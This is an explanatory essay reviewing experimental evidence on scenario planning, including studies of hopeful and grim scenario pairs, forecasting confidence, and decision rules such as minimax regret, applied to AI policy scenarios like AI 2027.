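The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts each recommended one of four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The strategies ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to allocating money to that kind of infrastructure as a whole, the most flexible. Their 351 recommendations divided as follows.

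| Strategy | Before the scenarios | After the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

Half the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed immediate investment whatever the future held. They also accept that scenarios may have limited power to make people more flexible.

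### What a control group would have shown

None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies were using the experts' answers in their real planning. We therefore don't know what the same people would have recommended after spending a day on the same investments without any scenarios. Hearing arguments from people in other industries and having several days to reconsider could also have changed their answers. The afternoon session steered them towards investments that held up across the scenarios, and the questionnaire included information on which strategies were more flexible. The researchers promised anonymity to reduce any pressure to please the organisers, but some experts may still have given the answer they thought was expected. We can't tell how much of the fall from 65 to 50 per cent was caused by the scenarios.

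Phadnis and colleagues calculated that chance would produce so large a fall less than once in a thousand times. This probably also understates the role of chance, because their test treats the 351 recommendations as independent, but each expert made 13 of them and one person's answers are not independent. The fall amounts to 53 recommendations, so as few as five experts could account for all of it.

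The morning results provide some evidence despite the lack of a control group, because scenarios were assigned at random. Every group had a discussion, a video and a vote, so these can't easily explain why each group's judgements moved towards what suited its own scenario. The evidence that a scenario changes people's judgements is therefore stronger than the evidence that working with several scenarios makes people more flexible.

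### Students and a strategy game

Control groups are easier to include when the participants are students. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate students of management and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on their wording. For example, a plan that saves 600 jobs out of 1,000 sounds better than one that loses 400. Scenario planning also had a more positive effect on the students' decision quality than traditional planning tools did.

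The result on framing is encouraging for AI policy, where each side has its own preferred wording. The result on quality is weaker because the students rated their own decisions, as Phadnis and colleagues note. They may have liked the method even if it did little for them. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, reports that decision-makers enjoy receiving scenarios and believe in their merits, but that experiments show only "circumstantial" benefits for how well they forecast.

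Scenarios did less well in an experiment that scored the options people came up with. The University of Twente's *The science of success* (2018) describes how about 70 master's students proposed strategic options, half after using scenarios and half after using SWOT analysis, a standard way of listing an organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The SWOT group's options scored higher for value on average, and slightly higher for novelty. But the scenario group's scores varied more, and it produced more of the very best options.

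The Twente team regards this as a success for scenarios, and for a technology company it may be one. A company can collect dozens of ideas and keep two, but a government choosing a single AI law would first need a way to tell the excellent options from the poor ones. The greater spread also contrasts with the fishery experiment, in which scenarios led people towards safer policies. The students were inventing options, whereas the fishery participants mostly compared them. Scenarios may make people more adventurous when they invent options and more careful when they compare them, but two experiments are too few to establish that.

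Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a clearer measure of success. They had people play several rounds of a business game where players had to abandon their old strategy to win. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. Imagining different futures helped less if players had done very well with the old strategy. Leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center, who in 2006 rejected scenarios about commercial spaceflight, also had a history of success.

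Because the game had a winning strategy, Healey and Hodgkinson could show that scenarios helped people make a better choice, not just a different one. But the game rewarded switching strategies, and the same readiness to switch would have done harm in a market where the old strategy still worked. To find out whether scenarios improve judgement, researchers would also need to test whether people who use them keep their current strategy when they should.

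### When robustness is worth its price

The fishery experiment comes closest to showing that a robust choice was also a better one. All five robust policies were among the eighteen with a high expected value, so participants could protect themselves against bad futures without giving up much on average. The researchers had designed the options that way, and in real life such protection usually requires giving up more.

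Suppose the couple in the factory town could rent instead, at an extra cost of £30,000 over ten years whether or not the factory closed. If they bought, they would lose £60,000 if it closed and nothing if it stayed open. Renting is the robust choice because it limits their loss to £30,000. But if the chance of closure really is 30 per cent, buying would cost them only £18,000 on average, so by renting they would pay £12,000 for safety. That is sensible if losing £60,000 would ruin them, but wasteful if they could easily absorb the loss. Formal rules exist for making this trade, but knowing that the couple chose the robust option isn't enough to judge whether they chose well.

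Some of the consequences people fear from AI are much worse than a bad house purchase, and some are permanent, so it is reasonable to give up more for protection and to think hard about the worst case. But it matters who supplies that worst case. In the fishery it came from the researchers' model, while in a pair of AI scenarios it comes from whoever writes the pessimistic one. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates, in which real but one-sided briefing material could dramatically alter how people saw the future and what scenarios they wrote.

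Scenario writers may also be too cautious. In a controlled experiment in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), participants gave values for extreme outcomes. Those asked for "plausible" outcomes gave much the same values as those asked for "probable" ones, and only those asked for "surprising" outcomes gave more extreme values. An action that is robust across a set of scenarios may therefore be robust across only a narrow range of outcomes. For example, a policy could work well in both endings of the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" pair, where the danger is a wave of ransomware, but be useless against the AI takeover in *AI 2027*.

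Flexibility also has disadvantages. Chermack and colleagues describe work by Han Smit and Thras Moraitis on the tension between waiting, which lets an investor adapt, and committing early, which can pre-empt rivals. A mining company that waits to see where prices go before buying a mine may lose it to a competitor.

Commitment matters in some AI policies too. If either government could easily leave the deal between America and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the other would have less reason to join. An official who had learned from a scenario workshop to prefer flexible options might weaken the treaty by making it easier to leave. But flexibility has little downside when a government hires people who can test AI systems, because it would have work for them in almost any of the published futures. Phadnis and colleagues didn't measure whether the experts who moved to flexible strategies were right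 to do so, and it would take decades to find out.

### Few results from real organisations

There is little evidence on what happens after people leave the workshop. The European Environment Agency's review gives one encouraging example from a series of workshops on climate change, where managers and stakeholders of a California water agency came to understand the challenges better and changed their views on how to respond. However, this is evidence about beliefs rather than decisions. The review also cites a study of foresight more generally, which found that it had limited relevance to practical policy decisions. According to another source in the review, managers may reject a scenario if it contains a threat they have no workable way to meet. The race ending of *AI 2027* could have this effect on officials in a small country with no AI companies of its own.

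Studies of companies have the same problem with cause and effect as the earlier research on British water suppliers. According to *The impact of futures skills on decision making*, Rohrbeck and Kum found in 2018 that companies well prepared for the future had 33 per cent higher profitability and 200 per cent higher growth than average firms. But profitable companies can more easily afford a planning department, and being prepared for the future involves much more than using scenarios.

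Frith and Tapinos (2020) found the same weakness in a later review, *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*. They write that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning is effective, but rarely has a robust or standard way to provide evidence for how its recommended features work.

Chermack and colleagues wrote in 2026 that scenario planning had helped leaders develop more flexible strategies. They cited research by Phadnis and colleagues, including the workshops described above. Shardul Phadnis is also one of the six scholars who wrote the 2026 article. For the method's wider benefits, they cited a 1993 article by Paul Schoemaker, another of the six, and a 2023 review of earlier reviews by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette. Schoemaker called the evidence for scenario planning "anecdotal" in 2004. The 2023 review doesn't add a new study to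 the very few that have measured results in organisations.

Scenarios sometimes have little effect on decisions. Belinda Wade and others studied 24 large Australian companies and their climate scenarios. According to a summary by Chermack and colleagues, many of the companies treated the scenarios as "box-ticking". Most gave little detail about how the scenarios had informed their strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management.

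### From fish and freight to AI

None of these trials tested whether scenarios about AI improve AI policy. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared a traditional scenario workshop with an AI-assisted one among 32 managers at three Taiwanese firms, but AI was a tool for planning, not the subject of the plans.

The trials didn't test a hopeful and a grim scenario as a pair, either. Phadnis and colleagues used three or four scenarios, and participants in the fishery experiment could explore a wide range of futures. Someone who considers only two futures has fewer chances to discover where a policy fails. A policy might look robust because it works both when AI stalls and when it becomes superintelligent, but could still fail if AI puts millions out of work without escaping human control.

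In both studies, people also faced circumstances outside their control. Participants in the fishery experiment couldn't decide how many fish there were, and the freight experts couldn't choose the future of the American economy. The evidence therefore applies better to circumstance pairs, such as the two "Plateau" endings, than to choice pairs, such as the endings of *AI 2027*. An American president reading *AI 2027* would need to know whether slowing down really leads to the better ending.

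People in the successful experiments also did more than read. In the fishery experiment they tried out policies on a model, and at the freight workshops they spent a day arguing about specific investments. Someone who only reads *AI 2027* does neither. Officials who test their policies against the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* do something more similar, but unlike the fishery's managers, they have no agreed model to calculate the results.

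## How does reading a hopeful and a grim scenario together affect judgement?

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) ran the most direct test of a scenario pair so far, reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. They found that people who read a hopeful and a grim scenario made worse forecasts and worse decisions than people who read neither. The participants were students estimating sales of phones and tablets, a task very different from AI policy, but the researchers knew the right answer and could measure each reader's error.

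### Six products and 750 units

The 68 participants were business students at Bilkent University in Turkey, all taking a course in forecasting. Each received graphs showing 20 weeks of demand for six products. For each product, they forecast demand in week 21, gave the probability that actual demand would fall within 5 per cent of their forecast, and decided how many units to order. The factory could make 750 units altogether.

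The researchers generated every demand graph by adding random noise to a constant 125 units a week, so demand had no trend. The noise had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the other three. The best forecast for week 21 was therefore 125 units for every product, whatever had happened in week 20.

The students were randomly assigned to three groups. One group of 23 saw only the graphs, another 23 also read a weakly worded pair of scenarios for each product, and the remaining 22 read a strongly worded pair instead. Each scenario was one paragraph long and labelled only "A" or "B". In the weak pair for a phone called Product K, the hopeful scenario praised the design and price and suggested that demand might rise slightly. In the grim one, the company had fallen out with the supplier of a key part, and customers who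 heard about it might buy somewhat less. The strong pair had the same content in more emphatic wording.

| | No scenarios | Weak pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.88 | 24.27 | 23.37 |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665.2 | 628.4 | 642.9 |
| Average chance of having enough stock | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |

The error, measured as the distance between a forecast and 125, was about 40 per cent larger for students who had read a pair of scenarios. Chance alone would produce differences this large only about four times in a thousand. Commercial forecasting software using the same graphs had an average error of 10.67.

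The damage to the orders was smaller. Ordering 125 units of everything would have given the highest possible expected sales, 695.8 units. Students without scenarios fell about 31 units short of that, and those with the weak pair about 67. A planner might reasonably accept lower sales to run out of stock less often, so Goodwin and colleagues also compared the plans on both measures at once. On average, a plan made without scenarios beat 12.57 of the 23 weak-pair plans, while a weak-pair plan beat 3.39 of the 23 made without scenarios.

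The students also made other mistakes, and most people in every group left some of the factory's capacity unused. To find out what had caused the gap between the groups, the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the software's, kept any margin the student had added or subtracted, and adjusted the orders to use all 750 units. After these changes, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The pairs therefore seem to have made the orders worse by making the forecasts worse.

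### Just as overconfident, and pleased with the scenarios

Showing people two opposite futures is partly meant to remind them how uncertain the future is. To check whether this worked, the researchers converted each student's stated confidence into the spread of demand it implied. If a student forecasts 140 units and is 80 per cent sure that demand will be within 5 per cent of that, between 133 and 147, the implied standard deviation is about 5.5 units. The true figure was 12.5 or 25.

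Only 6 of the 408 estimates were too high. The average implied spread was about 5 or 6 units in all three groups and nearly the same for steady and erratic products, although the students could see the difference on the graphs. *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989) had reported a similar error among 350 MBA students, who adjusted their ranges strongly for a trend but too little for randomness.

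Reading a pair of scenarios made no significant difference to this overconfidence. In their conference slides, *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020) list "Scenarios reduce overconfidence" among the results of their own experiment, but the published figures do not support that claim.

The students nevertheless rated the weak pair of scenarios 4.38 out of 5, on average, for usefulness in constructing forecasts, and the strong pair 4.25. Their average ratings for realism, clarity and providing important information were also above 4. An official may likewise sincerely say that a pair of AI scenarios helped when it did not.

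### How half of a pair drops out

People who forecast from a graph tend to put too much weight on the last point. The students without scenarios did this to an extreme degree. If demand for one of the steadier products had ended 20 units above its average, they typically forecast about 21 units above average for the following week, even though the rise was random.

Students who had read a pair typically forecast about 30 units above average, so they expected the blip to grow by half. When demand had ended below average, they made the same mistake in the other direction. These figures come from the researchers' regression, a statistical model of what drove the errors. For each unit between the last point and the average, the forecast moved by 1.06 units without scenarios and by a further 0.46 with them. This extra 0.46 is the "interaction" between the graph and the scenarios, meaning that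 people reacted more strongly to the graph when they had read scenarios. Chance alone would produce an interaction this large about once in a thousand times.

Goodwin and colleagues use selective attention to explain why two opposing scenarios have this effect rather than cancelling out. Demand for Product K fell from 123 units to 99 in the final week. A student who sees that drop then reads about the supplier dispute, which seems to explain it, and about the phone's good reviews, which don't. The student concludes that the trouble has started, ignores the good reviews and forecasts a further fall. When the next graph ends with a rise, the hopeful scenario seems to be the one coming true. Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal (2020) write in *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts* that each scenario gave people a justification for the movement they had just seen. Earlier psychologists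 had found that people often deal with conflicting clues by ignoring the ones that disagree with the rest.

This explanation also fits the finding that the pairs pushed forecasts up for some products and down for others, leaving the students neither more hopeful nor gloomier overall. Students who gave both scenarios equal weight would have kept their forecasts close to 125. Demand was as likely to be above average as below it, so giving the scenarios equal space was fair, and the harm the pairs did was not due to false balance.

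However, the researchers inferred selective attention from the pattern of errors and did not record which scenario each student believed. They also had no group that read only one scenario, or a neutral description of the same length, so we can't tell whether a pair is worse than a single scenario. Perhaps any talk of rising and falling demand makes people expect bigger movements.

The experiment also put the scenarios at a disadvantage because they contained no useful information. The supplier dispute had no effect on the demand that the researchers generated. In a real company, such a dispute might well reduce sales, and a forecaster who took it seriously could beat one who looked only at the graph. AI scenarios are meant to introduce readers to causes they hadn't considered, and this experiment could not test whether that improves forecasts.

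Stronger wording made no significant difference to the students' forecasts. The researchers suggest that the two versions may have been too similar, or that people find it hard to turn the strength of a verbal argument into a number. If the second explanation is right, softening the language of a grim AI scenario may do little to make readers' estimates more accurate.

### Each ending changes how the other looks

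The students had to make one forecast of the real future. Readers also use a scenario to imagine what would follow if it came true, and a second scenario can distort that judgement too. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) tested this in two experiments, using product demand and a stock market index. Participants forecast what would happen in a best or worst case, some after seeing only that scenario and others after seeing the opposite one as well.

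People who read both a best-case and a worst-case scenario made higher forecasts for the best case, and lower forecasts for the worst, than people who read only one scenario. They were also more confident in these forecasts. The second scenario should have made no difference, because a forecast of how many phones a company will sell during a long supplier dispute doesn't depend on whether the dispute might never happen.

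This matters most for choice pairs, where readers judge how much the choice matters by how different the endings are. If seeing both endings makes the good one look better and the bad one look worse, readers will overestimate how much the choice matters. In *AI 2027*, for example, the hopeful ending leaves a small committee in control of superintelligent AI. Readers might find that ending alarming on its own but happy next to human extinction, and the committee's vote to slow down may seem to achieve more than it does. Nobody has tested this on readers of *AI 2027*, and phone sales are much easier to put on a single scale than political futures.

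The same exaggeration could occasionally be useful. People usually give ranges that are too narrow. A planner who uses their best-case and worst-case forecasts as the ends of a range might get a more realistic range by showing them both scenarios. The added confidence would be harder to defend, because the second scenario gives no new evidence about what would happen in the first.

### Why studies of confidence disagree

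Researchers have variously reported that reading several scenarios raises people's confidence, lowers it or has no effect on it. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios to people forecasting sales from graphs. According to Goodwin and colleagues, these forecasters became more confident but no more accurate. Schnaars and Topol also suggested that readers might pick a favourite scenario and discount the others.

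In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 students read no scenarios, one or two, then made forecasts for the next fifty years on topics such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, 2013), people received graphs and a computer model's forecasts, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. The scenarios again increased confidence.

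In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked his MBA students to choose strategic issues that interested them, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and forecast the relevant figures. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges around their forecasts, which implies that they had become less sure.

| Study | Who wrote the scenarios | Effect on confidence |
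|---|---|---|
| Schnaars and Topol | Researchers | Rose |
| Schoemaker | Participants | Fell |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Researchers | Rose |
| Önkal and colleagues, 2013 | Researchers | Rose |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Researchers | No change on average |
| Goodwin and colleagues, phones and tablets | Researchers | No significant change |

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noticed in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* that, in the studies available at the time, confidence rose when researchers supplied the scenarios and fell when participants wrote their own. Perhaps people find their own alternatives more plausible and more relevant to their concerns. Someone who has just thought of three ways to miss a sales target may find them harder to ignore than three described on a handout.

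Phadnis and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, Schoemaker had no control group, so some of the change in his students might have happened without scenarios. His students also knew more about their subjects than most undergraduates know about the murder rate fifty years from now. A scenario may be the only story available to a reader who knows little, making a guess feel better founded, but it may show a reader who already has a story that there are others.

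The studies also measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished between how confident people say they are and how uncertain they think the quantity is. Someone may give a wide range for the world's population in fifty years and still feel more confident that they have thought the question through. In their experiment, the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty about the quantity, but two conflicting scenarios did not reduce confidence. A study that collects confidence ratings and one that collects ranges could therefore disagree and both be right.

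No single explanation covers every result. Who wrote the scenarios cannot explain why supplied scenarios left average confidence unchanged at the freight workshops and among the phone-sales forecasters. But none of the studies in the table found that supplied scenarios lowered average confidence, and readers of published AI pairs are also given scenarios that others wrote.

Lower confidence would not necessarily mean more accurate forecasts. Newby-Clark and colleagues report that Schoemaker's scenarios had no effect on accuracy, and that studies by other researchers found higher accuracy in one case and lower accuracy in another.

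### People discount grim stories about their own plans

Newby-Clark and colleagues ran five experiments on something people know well and care about. In one, 99 students each named an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best-case and a worst-case story about how they would complete it, in either order, and the rest wrote neither. All the students then predicted when they would finish.

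Writing both a best-case and a worst-case story made no significant difference to the students' predictions of when they would finish. On average, they expected to finish 1.83 days before the deadline and finished 0.70 days before it. They finished about three days early in their best-case stories and 0.38 days early in their worst-case stories, so the worst-case stories were more accurate. Only one student predicted missing the deadline, but fifteen missed it.

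The students might have found their worst cases far-fetched. To test this, the researchers asked another group to write a hopeful or grim story about filing their tax returns, and told them whether to make it plausible or implausible. Plausibility affected predictions only when the story was hopeful. People who wrote a grim story they considered plausible were no more pessimistic about their own tax return than people who wrote an implausible one.

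Other students then read these stories and predicted when the writers would file. After reading a hopeful story, they predicted that the writer would file about 22 days before the deadline, compared with about 6 days after reading a grim one. They gave both kinds of story too much weight, predicting too early a date after hopeful stories and too late a date after grim ones.

Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard grim stories about their own projects because they want things to go well and believe they can overcome any obstacles. Feeling in control may matter as much as wanting success. In earlier studies, people changed their forecasts after they imagined their less favoured candidate winning a presidential election or explained why their own job search might fail. They had less control over those outcomes than over a school assignment.

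An executive at an AI company who reads a story in which the company loses control of its own system is rather like the student with the assignment. A legislator in a small country is more like one of the observers, and may overreact. A choice pair is meant to encourage action by showing that the people in charge can still steer events. But it could make the executive's problem worse by leading them to assume that they would never make the mistakes in the grim ending. This is a guess based on studies of homework and tax returns. Companies also make decisions in groups, which Newby-Clark and colleagues did not study.

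### Can readers be made to use both halves?

Goodwin and colleagues propose several ways to stop readers from disregarding one of the two scenarios. They did not test any of these in the phone and tablet experiment, and there is little evidence from other research on whether they work.

Readers could write their own scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues cite a paper by Newby-Clark and colleagues in support of this, but the support comes from that paper's summary of earlier research on confidence. In the paper's own experiments, people wrote both the hopeful and the grim scenario and still ignored the grim one. A 1994 study by Buehler and others was more promising. The researchers asked people to recall when they usually finished similar tasks, then write a story in which they finished the new one at that usual time. This had some success in reducing over-optimism, although the reminder of the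 past may have helped rather than the story.

INSEAD Knowledge describes research on equity analysts, who normally publish a single target price for a company's shares. Setting out several scenarios helped them give a fuller picture of the risks. But analysts know their companies well and put a value on each scenario, unlike someone reading a story about AI for the first time.

Another proposal is to have one group work on the hopeful scenario and another on the grim one before anyone makes a decision. The freight workshops gave each scenario its own group, which ensured that someone spent several hours on each. But Phadnis and colleagues did not measure whether this made forecasts more accurate.

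Önkal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 118 people. Each person received a set of graphs, a computer model's forecasts and only one half of each scenario pair. The researchers then paired people who had read the hopeful halves with people who had read the grim ones, and asked each of the 59 teams to agree on forecasts. When people worked alone, both the outlook of their scenario and the strength of its wording made a significant difference. In the teams, the effect of a strong hopeful scenario depended on how strong the grim one was, so the teams' forecasts reflected both halves. But the researchers mainly measured how far people moved from the model's forecasts, which doesn't show whether their forecasts became more accurate. The experiment also had no teams in which both members had read both halves, so it cannot show that splitting a pair works better than having each person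 read both halves.

A group could also appoint a devil's advocate to defend whichever scenario it is neglecting. Schwenk and Cosier tested devil's advocates on prediction tasks in 1980, but none of the experiments described here tried one with a scenario pair. In the phone and tablet experiment, the advocate would have had to defend different scenarios for different products, because which one people neglected depended on the latest movement in the graph. A permanent pessimist would therefore protect a committee only when the recent news is good.

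Finally, people could start with a statistical forecast and use scenarios to decide whether to change it. In the 2013 experiment, people who received scenarios along with a model's forecast changed the forecast less than those who received only the forecast. Changing the forecast less helps only when the model is good. It would have helped the forecasters of phones and tablets, because the software was more accurate than they were.

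### The latest news about AI

Readers of AI scenarios also have something like a graph to follow, because companies keep releasing models and evaluators keep publishing scores. If they treat this news as the students treated week 20, they will believe whichever scenario the news seems to match.

How easily a reader could overreact to news that seems to support one scenario depends on the pair. The two "Plateau" endings from the Centre for Future Generations differ in whether a large training run succeeds. A disappointing new model would make "A bright winter" look right, and an impressive one would make "Decentralised mayhem" look right. In *AI 2027*, AI advances almost equally fast in both endings, so news of a more capable model fits either. The endings differ in how people respond, so a reader would be more likely to overreact to news about a safety team being overruled or a government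 stepping in. Shared capability milestones may protect readers against one kind of selective reading if they remember which events the endings share, but no experiment has tested this.

Overreaction is also harder to identify with AI. Demand in the experiment had no trend, so the last movement was always noise and the right response was to ignore it. AI capabilities do have a trend. The software tasks that leading models could complete in METR's tests grew so much longer between 2024 and 2026 that averaging the earlier figures would have produced a forecast for 2026 that was far too low. Giving weight to the newest result may therefore be good judgement, and there is no benchmark like the experiment's 125 units for working out how much weight is too much.

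Policymakers usually have to choose an action and may never need to produce a single forecast. In the fishery experiment, paying more attention to the worst futures seems to have led people to robust policies. A reader who discards the grim scenario after a month of good news would lose that benefit.

Part of the question could be tested fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read no scenario, one ending or both, then ask them how likely particular AI events are within a year. Asking again after good news and after bad news would show whether the estimates of those who read both endings change more than the others'. Comparing the estimates with what happened would show which group was better calibrated.

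## How can two futures be used to find an action that holds up in both?

To choose a policy using a pair of scenarios, someone has to work out what each policy would yield in each future. The choice then depends on the rule used to compare the results. Three standard rules can lead to different policies even with only two futures, and adding a third future can change the choice again.

### Three policies and one milestone

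Suppose a government expects AI to reach a capability milestone, such as automating AI research, and must set its policy in advance. After the milestone, the new systems turn out to be easy to control in the optimistic future and hard to control in the pessimistic one. No policy affects which future occurs, so the two are a circumstance pair.

The government has three options. Under policy A, companies develop AI without restriction. Under policy B, a standing cap on training stops anyone from going much beyond the milestone. Under policy C, development continues, but the government pays for heavy public testing and keeps the capacity to deal with an emergency. The payoffs below are invented, and they measure how much better or worse off society ends up.

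| Policy | Hopeful future | Grim future | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unrestricted development | 100 | −100 | −100 | 120 |
| B: standing cap on training | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| C: testing and emergency capacity | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that the first step is to discard any dominated action. An action is dominated if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. This step eliminates none of the three actions here, because A is best in the hopeful future, B is best in the grim one, and C beats B in the hopeful future and A in the grim one.

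The most familiar rule is to choose the highest expected value. This means multiplying each payoff by the probability of its future and adding up the results. If p is the chance of the grim future, the expected values are:

- A: 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p
- B: 30(1 − p) + 20p = 30 − 10p
- C: 80(1 − p) + 0p = 80 − 80p

C beats A when p is more than 1/6, and beats B when p is less than 5/7. So C has the highest expected value when the chance of the grim future is between about 17 and 71 per cent. Two officials who put that chance at 25 and 65 per cent should both choose C, even though they disagree a great deal about the future.

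Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst payoff is highest, which here is B with 20. It requires no probabilities. Its weakness is that no other payoff affects the choice. A government using maximin would still choose B if C yielded 8,000 in the hopeful future, because C does slightly worse in the grim one.

Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities either. In the hopeful future the best payoff is A's 100, so the regret is 0 for A, 70 for B and 20 for C. In the grim future the best payoff is B's 20, so the regret is 120 for A, 0 for B and 20 for C. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that minimax regret and maximin, which people sometimes confuse, lead to the same choice only in special cases.

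Probabilities still matter when a decision rule doesn't use them. If the grim future were 95 per cent likely, B would have an expected value of 20.5 and C only 4, but minimax regret would still select C. The government can justify C with only a rough probability, but it needs some reason to think that p lies between 1/6 and 5/7. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies these rules to machines far more capable than humans, and finds no single best way to choose among undominated actions, only "reasonable" ways.

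The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If unrestricted development in the grim future would end in human extinction, −100 is far too mild. Changing that payoff to −10,000 gives C a higher expected value than A whenever the chance of the grim future is more than about 1 in 500. People who accept the new payoff have little reason to argue about whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent, since C is better than A at either figure. The change doesn't affect the choice between B and C, which depends on how much testing and emergency capacity would achieve if the systems proved hard to control.

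Regret also depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds policy D, a crash programme of defences that yields −50 in the hopeful future and 100 in the grim one. The best payoff in the grim future is now 100 instead of 20, so C's largest regret rises to 100 and B's only to 80. Minimax regret now selects B, even though the payoffs of B and C haven't changed and D isn't selected. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing the scenarios.

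A choice pair gives the reader less information. In *AI 2027*, the rows of the table would be the committee's two options, continuing and slowing down, and the columns would be whether or not the researchers can fix the AI in time. The two endings fill in only two of the four boxes. They describe what happens if the committee continues with an AI nobody has fixed, and what happens if it slows down and the repair works. The reader can't use any of the three rules to choose an option until somebody fills in the other two boxes.

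### A future that the pair left out

Both futures in the example contain the milestone, but AI might never reach it. Policy A would then yield 60, from ordinary but useful products. B would yield 50, because nobody would come near the cap and it costs little to administer. C would yield −20, because the government would have paid for a large testing and emergency service that went unused. In the hopeful future, heavy testing earns back most of its cost by making powerful systems safe to use widely.

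| Policy | Payoff if AI never reaches the milestone | Regret in that future | Largest regret across all three futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| C | −20 | 80 | 80 |

B is now the best choice under minimax regret. The expected-value case for C also weakens. If the hopeful and grim futures are equally likely once AI reaches the milestone, C still has the highest expected value only when the chance of never reaching the milestone is below about 18 per cent.

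Policy C held up in both scenarios but not across the futures they left out. This problem is easier to miss when both scenarios share a milestone, because the pair then excludes every future in which the milestone never comes. The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so someone testing policy C on all five would have found the problem.

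Planners in other fields have seen their choices change in this way. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier airport planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports something similar from a river basin in Tanzania, where designs robust to one group of climate scenarios differed in important ways from designs robust to another.

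But the choice of scenarios doesn't always matter so much. McPhail and colleagues tested its effect using an imaginary town that has to decide how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Too much pollution pushes the lake past an unknown threshold and damages it badly. The researchers compared 4,611 plans across 300 sets of scenarios and scored their robustness in several ways, including maximin and minimax regret. The scores often differed by more than 10 per cent between one kind of set and another. However, under most scoring methods, the plans ranked in nearly the same order whichever scenarios were used, so the town would usually have made a similar choice.

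This is less reassuring for someone with only two scenarios. The smallest set in the lake study had 20, and every set varied the same five quantities, such as how fast pollution flows in naturally and how fast the lake removes it. So the study shows that planners can sometimes sample a known range of futures in different ways without much harm, but not what happens when they leave out a kind of future altogether. McPhail and colleagues also expect their results to be specific to the lake.

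### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making that searches for such gaps systematically. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts start with a plan, use a computer model to see how it performs under hundreds or thousands of assumptions, and work out what the failures have in common. The people responsible for the plan then change it, and the analysts test it again. This runs the analysis "backward" compared with the usual approach, in which analysts predict the future and then recommend the best policy for it.

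One of their clients was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent, without considering climate change. Two years later, RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures running to 2030. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

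The analysts then used scenario discovery, a set of statistical methods that search the simulations for a short description of the conditions in which a plan fails. They had varied six uncertain factors, but only a combination of three led to high costs:

- rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent
- the share of rain soaking down into the aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent
- climate change affected imported water more than expected

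If all three happened, the plan would be expensive, but if even one didn't, it should do reasonably well. The analysts found the scenario in which all three happen by looking for the plan's weakness, without having to imagine it first and write a story around it. Doing the same with policy C in the invented example would show that its worst regret comes when AI never reaches the milestone, a future that someone setting out to write one hopeful and one grim story might never consider.

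The agency could then compare ways of improving the plan. Checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap passed a set threshold, reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also expand recycling and store more surplus water for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. Making every improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. These counts aren't probabilities, because nobody knew how likely each set of assumptions was.

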